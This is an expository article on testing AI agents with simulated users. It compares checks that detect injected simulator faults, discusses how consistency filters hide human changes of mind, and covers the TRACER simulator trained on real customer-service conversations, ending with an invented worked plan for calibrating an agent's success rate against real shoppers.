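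Like the stance gap, this measures effect fidelity, and it is harder to pass by copying. The classifier recognised nearly all conversations from these two kinds of simulator, yet the simulators reacted to bad service in a human way. For testing an agent, the reaction probably matters more than the wording.

But the result covers only one kind of bad assistant. A simulator that grows frustrated with irrelevant suggestions may not react like a person to an assistant that is slow, repetitive or confidently wrong. A language model also judged the frustration, and its judgments showed a larger difference between the two recommenders than people's own reports did.

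### Ten ways to damage a simulator

Zhou and colleagues tested which checks work by deliberately adding faults to a simulator. They used real sessions in which people had worked with agents on projects such as web apps, games and designs. For each session, a language model wrote a profile of the user, and a simulator replayed the session twice with the same agent, once normally and once with a particular fault. A useful check should give the faulty replay a lower score.

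They tried this with four existing sets of checks: the one from *SimulatorArena*; SWE-Together, which replays developers' coding sessions; the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index; and the checks in *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing agents with simulated users. They counted a fault as detected if at least one score in the set fell reliably.

| Fault in the simulated user | *SimulatorArena* | *VISTA* | SWE-Together |
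|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent and excuses its mistakes | no | no | no |
| Stays dissatisfied however well the agent does | yes | yes | yes |
| Approves broken work | yes | no | no |
| Stops too early | no | no | yes |
| States every requirement at the start | yes | yes | yes |
| Pursues a different goal | no | yes | no |
| Loses its list of requirements | no | no | yes |
| Writes in a different style | yes | no | yes |
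| Helps the agent find its bugs | yes | yes | yes |
| Switches to another language | yes | yes | no |

The checks from *SimulatorArena* and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and those from *VISTA* detected five. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, while the researchers' own new set of checks detected all ten.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because Zhou and colleagues designed both the faults and the winning checks. Their set also has eight main scores to *VISTA*'s three, which gave it more chances to detect a fault. If eight independent scores had nothing to do with a fault, at least one would still appear to fall reliably about 18% of the time (1 − 0.975⁸), compared with 7% for three scores. Most of the new set's results were too clear to be luck, but a fairer test would use faults that somebody else had chosen.

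The older checks failed when the simulated user approved broken work. The combined scores of *SimulatorArena*, *VISTA* and SWE-Together were higher for the damaged replay in 63% to 71% of pairs, counting ties as half. A user who complains less causes less friction and can look more consistent. A developer who picks the simulator with the best combined score could therefore choose one that lets bad agents pass.

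It is also much easier to detect a fault across hundreds of conversations than to identify a single bad one. Zhou and colleagues took their best score for individual conversations and set the pass mark so that 5% of the damaged conversations passed. Only 10% of the undamaged simulated conversations passed at that mark. With a score unrelated to the damage, 5% of both groups would have passed, so this score would be of little use for filtering out individual bad conversations.

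Human raters were not much better. When they compared the damaged and undamaged replays, they picked the damaged one 56% of the time, counting unsure answers as half right. Even when the simulated user switched language after its first message, they were right only 68% of the time. That fault should have been easy to see, so the raters may not have been looking for the right things.

The new checks have blind spots of their own. One of them measures how much more often users respond negatively after an agent makes an error. If Δ is that increase, the score is

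100 × (1 − |Δ(simulated) − Δ(real)| / 2)

If an error makes real users 20 percentage points more likely to respond negatively and the simulated users don't react to it, the simulator still scores 90 out of 100.

### Forgetting and wavering are missing from the ten

None of the ten faults makes a simulated user waver, and only one resembles forgetting. Zhou and colleagues describe that fault as forgotten requirements, but the simulator never has the list of requirements, whereas a real customer knows at the start that she wants a dim lamp and loses track of it later. The simulator can also reread any requirements the user stated in the opening message, which remain in the damaged replay.

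A simulated user with the wrong goal pursues it as steadily as it would have pursued the right one.

Two faults are closer to excessive consistency. The dissatisfied user keeps the same opinion whatever the agent does, and the user who states every requirement at the start discovers no new ones later. But the researchers did not create either fault by starting with a user who contradicts herself as often as people do and making her more consistent. It is still unknown whether any of these checks would detect a population of simulated customers who never contradicted themselves.

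A simulated user may skip a change of mind that the real user went through. In one real session, a user setting up a voice assistant accepted a Colombian voice, had problems with it, and then asked for a Mexican one. The simulated user asked for the Mexican voice the first time the subject came up. The researchers present this as a user revealing a requirement too early, but it also removes the change of mind. The simulator's profile describes the whole session, so the simulated user can start with a preference that the real one reached only through experience.

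A second example shows how hard it is to judge a change of mind in a replay. A real user wanted a picture of a payment card in "HD 8k" and kept asking for high definition. The simulated user noticed that its picture was only 1920 by 1080 pixels, decided that this was enough for WhatsApp, and approved it. Zhou and colleagues reasonably treat this as a failure to preserve the user's requirement, because the real user never dropped it. But the real user had a different conversation with a different agent, and nobody knows what that person would have done in this one.

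### When inconsistency counts as an error

Some tests throw out inconsistent simulated users before scoring the agent. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, search for simulated customers who are difficult to deal with but still want what the task says they want. A language model judges every conversation. To pass, the user must "not contradict previously stated constraints, goals, or booking intentions", sound natural, make progress, avoid repetition and keep pursuing the goal. The researchers discard conversations that fail and try again, up to 15 times per task, until they have five valid ones.

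The search itself also steers away from contradictions. It looks for the instructions to the simulated user that give the highest value of

R = −(share of the task the agent completes) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

Making the agent fail completely adds at most one point, while a single contradiction can subtract five. The customers found this way can be rushed, vague or anxious, but they are unlikely to reverse themselves. In one of the published conversations, a customer first wants to return a broken office chair and then decides to exchange it, but the task's instructions called for that change.

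*VISTA* uses a judge that fails a simulated user who contradicts or abandons the assigned goal. The judge compares the user's messages with the assignment, not with her earlier messages. A customer assigned to buy a dim lamp would probably fail if she came to prefer a bright one, but she could contradict herself about delivery and still pass this check if the assignment didn't mention delivery. A separate judge fails users who contradict or invent facts, so a customer who sincerely misremembered a promise of free delivery could fail.

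These rules protect scoring that allows only one correct outcome. Sharma and colleagues also need theirs because their search could otherwise make agents fail simply by having customers change the task. Their customers were difficult even though they stayed consistent. In τ-bench's shop, the chance that Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in all four attempts fell from 32% with ordinary simulated customers to 10% with the difficult ones.

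The filter also removes human behaviour. Suppose a realistic simulator produces 100 conversations, and the customer changes their mind in 10 of them. If the judge rejects eight of those ten, only two of the remaining 92 conversations contain a change of mind. If the agent succeeds with 70% of steady customers and 40% of those who change their minds, its real success rate is 67%, and its score after filtering is 69%. The score rises by only two points, but the developer has lost most of the conversations that would have revealed the weakness. Retrying until a customer behaves consistently hides this loss, unless the developer also publishes how many conversations the judge rejected and why.

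It would be better to keep these conversations and score them separately. A person could sort them into simulator mistakes and plausible human revisions. For the revisions, the program could compare the final order with the customer's latest confirmed wish rather than the original instruction.

### Simulators trained on real users

The evidence is mixed on whether training simulators on real conversations helps with all of this. Models trained this way, such as UserLM-8B, stayed in role better than assistant models prompted to play users. But agents did worse on τ-bench when the user was a model trained to imitate people than when it was a real person.

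TRACER gives the strongest evidence that training helps, provided the model learns from more than the wording. Chen and colleagues trained it on 8,040 real customer-service conversations in two stages. It first learned to imitate each message and Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate of how interested the customer seemed. It then talked to a fixed assistant and earned rewards when its interest score rose and fell as the real customer's had and ended at the same level.

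People reach the same decision at different speeds, so the comparison uses dynamic time warping, which can match one turn in one conversation to several turns in the other. If a real customer's interest goes 2, 3, 1 and the simulated customer's goes 2, 2, 3, 1, the method matches both simulated 2s to the real 2 and finds no difference. Comparing the first three turns one by one would give a difference of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. A separate penalty applies if the conversation is too long or too short.

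| Customer | Gave contact details | Same outcome as the matching real customer |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 51.2% | – |
| TRACER, 7-billion-parameter version | 50.5% | 79.2% |
| The same model after imitation only | 12.2% | 57.6% |
| HumanLM, retrained on the same data | 13.2% | 57.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, with a prompt only | 79.7% | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a prompt only | 5.8% | 50.7% |

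HumanLM is an earlier simulator that describes the user's state of mind in words and learns to match real responses. Its poor result here comes from a competitor's version, so its own developers might have done better. Comparing the two versions of TRACER is more convincing, because they are the same model before and after it learned from outcomes. The model already sounded fairly human after learning by imitation, and learning from outcomes then corrected how often it said yes.

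The 79% accuracy is well above the 51% from predicting that everyone gives their details. But it may depend on the profiles, which include personality and initial intent. A profile inferred from a finished conversation can reveal part of the ending, as happened in the voice-assistant example.

TRACER also did well on two other checks. In the first, three annotators judged whether a customer's interest should rise, fall or stay the same after different assistant actions. TRACER matched 81% of the expected rises and 89% of the expected falls, so its simulated customers can lose interest, which happens too rarely in ordinary simulators. In the second, TRACER ranked seven assistants by how many customers they won over, and the order was almost the same as when people played the customers (a Spearman correlation of 0.96). Both checks compare TRACER with what people expected or acted out, not with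 what real customers did.

These results conflict with the τ-bench ones less than they seem to, because the two tests measure different things. The TRACER evaluation measured whether the simulated customer made the same decision as the real one. τ-bench needs a customer who carries out an assigned task, and a model trained on real people may be worse at that because real people have no assignment. Another example is MIMESIS-9B, a trained simulator that came last of six overall in the study of the ten faults. It matched real users' general behaviour about as well as the τ²-Bench simulator did, but it was the worst at keeping to the particular user's goals and requirements. It also received less information than some of the others, only a goal and the agent's messages.

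The evidence for TRACER's strengths so far comes mainly from one kind of decision, whether to hand over contact details, and from a smaller test in financial customer service. Its training doesn't reward it for forgetting what the assistant told it or for answering a repeated question differently.

### A worked plan for one simulator

Suppose a lamp shop's developers want to test its agent with simulated customers and want to know whether they can trust the result. The plan below draws on the methods above and on the earlier experiments on consistency and memory. No published study seems to have carried out all of it, and the figures are invented.

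**Repeated questions.** Developers can ask 100 customers the same 20 questions about lamps and delivery three times, two weeks apart. They build a simulated version of each customer without using these answers, ask it the same questions three times, and compare how often the real and simulated customers contradict themselves. If real customers change their answers 15% of the time and simulated ones 3%, the simulator is too consistent, even if its answers are otherwise accurate. Raising the model's temperature might make the two rates match, so the developers also check whether both groups change their answers on the same questions. The third round helps to separate random variation from real changes of mind.

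**Delayed recall.** In an ordinary chat, the agent mentions five facts, such as the delivery charge and the rule that sale items can't be returned. Half of the customers get a surprise test ten minutes later and the other half after two days. Nobody takes both tests, because the first would refresh their memory. The developers count correct answers, "don't know" and confident wrong answers separately. They also compare which facts people and simulated customers forget.

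The developers randomly assign each person and each simulated customer to one of two agents. The agents are identical except that only one mentions that the chosen lamp costs more.

| Customers who change their choice | Price not mentioned | Price mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Simulated customers | 10% | 14% | +4 points |

The simulator matches the human level in the first situation but shows only a fifth of the human effect. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the human difference is about eight points, so a gap this large would be clear but a gap of five points would not. A third agent could get the customer's request slightly wrong when summing up the order, to test how often real and simulated customers object.

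Before relying on these three checks, the developers should test them on deliberately broken versions of the simulator: one that always gives the same answer, one that can't see anything older than five messages, and one that changes its wishes at random. If the checks don't detect these faults, they need more people or better questions.

The last step uses a small sample of real people to correct the agent's score. The developers ask 1,000 customers what they are looking for and start a simulated customer from each answer. They also invite 100 of these customers, chosen at random, to shop with the agent using their own money. These customers can change their minds, so a conversation counts as a success if the order matches what the customer wants at the end.

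The agent succeeds with 78% of the 1,000 simulated customers. The results for the 100 pairs are:

| | Success with the simulated customer | Failure with the simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the person | 60 | 6 |
| Failure with the person | 16 | 18 |

In this group the agent succeeds with 66% of people and 76% of their simulated versions. The corrected estimate is

H + λ × (S_all − S_sample)

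where H is the success rate with people, S_all is the rate with all the simulated customers and S_sample is the rate with the simulated versions of the 100 people. The weight λ is the covariance between the human and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones, which here is 0.54. The estimate is therefore 66 + 0.54 × (78 − 76), or about 67%. The simulator alone had overstated the agent's success by 11 points.

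Most of this correction comes from the 100 people. Adding the 1,000 simulated conversations only lowers the standard error from 4.7 points to 4.2, which is as good as testing 127 people without them. With many simulated conversations, testing n people is about as precise as testing n / (1 − ρ²) people without a simulator, where ρ is the correlation between the human and simulated results. A correlation of 0.3 makes 100 people equivalent to 110, and 0.9 makes them equivalent to more than 500. So individual fidelity matters even to a developer who only wants an average, because a simulator saves almost no human testing if its conversations fail for different customers than the real ones do.

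The correction applies only to the agent and the kinds of customer in the sample. A new version of the agent may handle hesitant customers better, and subtracting the old 11 points would then make it look worse than it is. The developers don't have to repeat the whole plan for every version, but they need some new conversations between the agent and real people.
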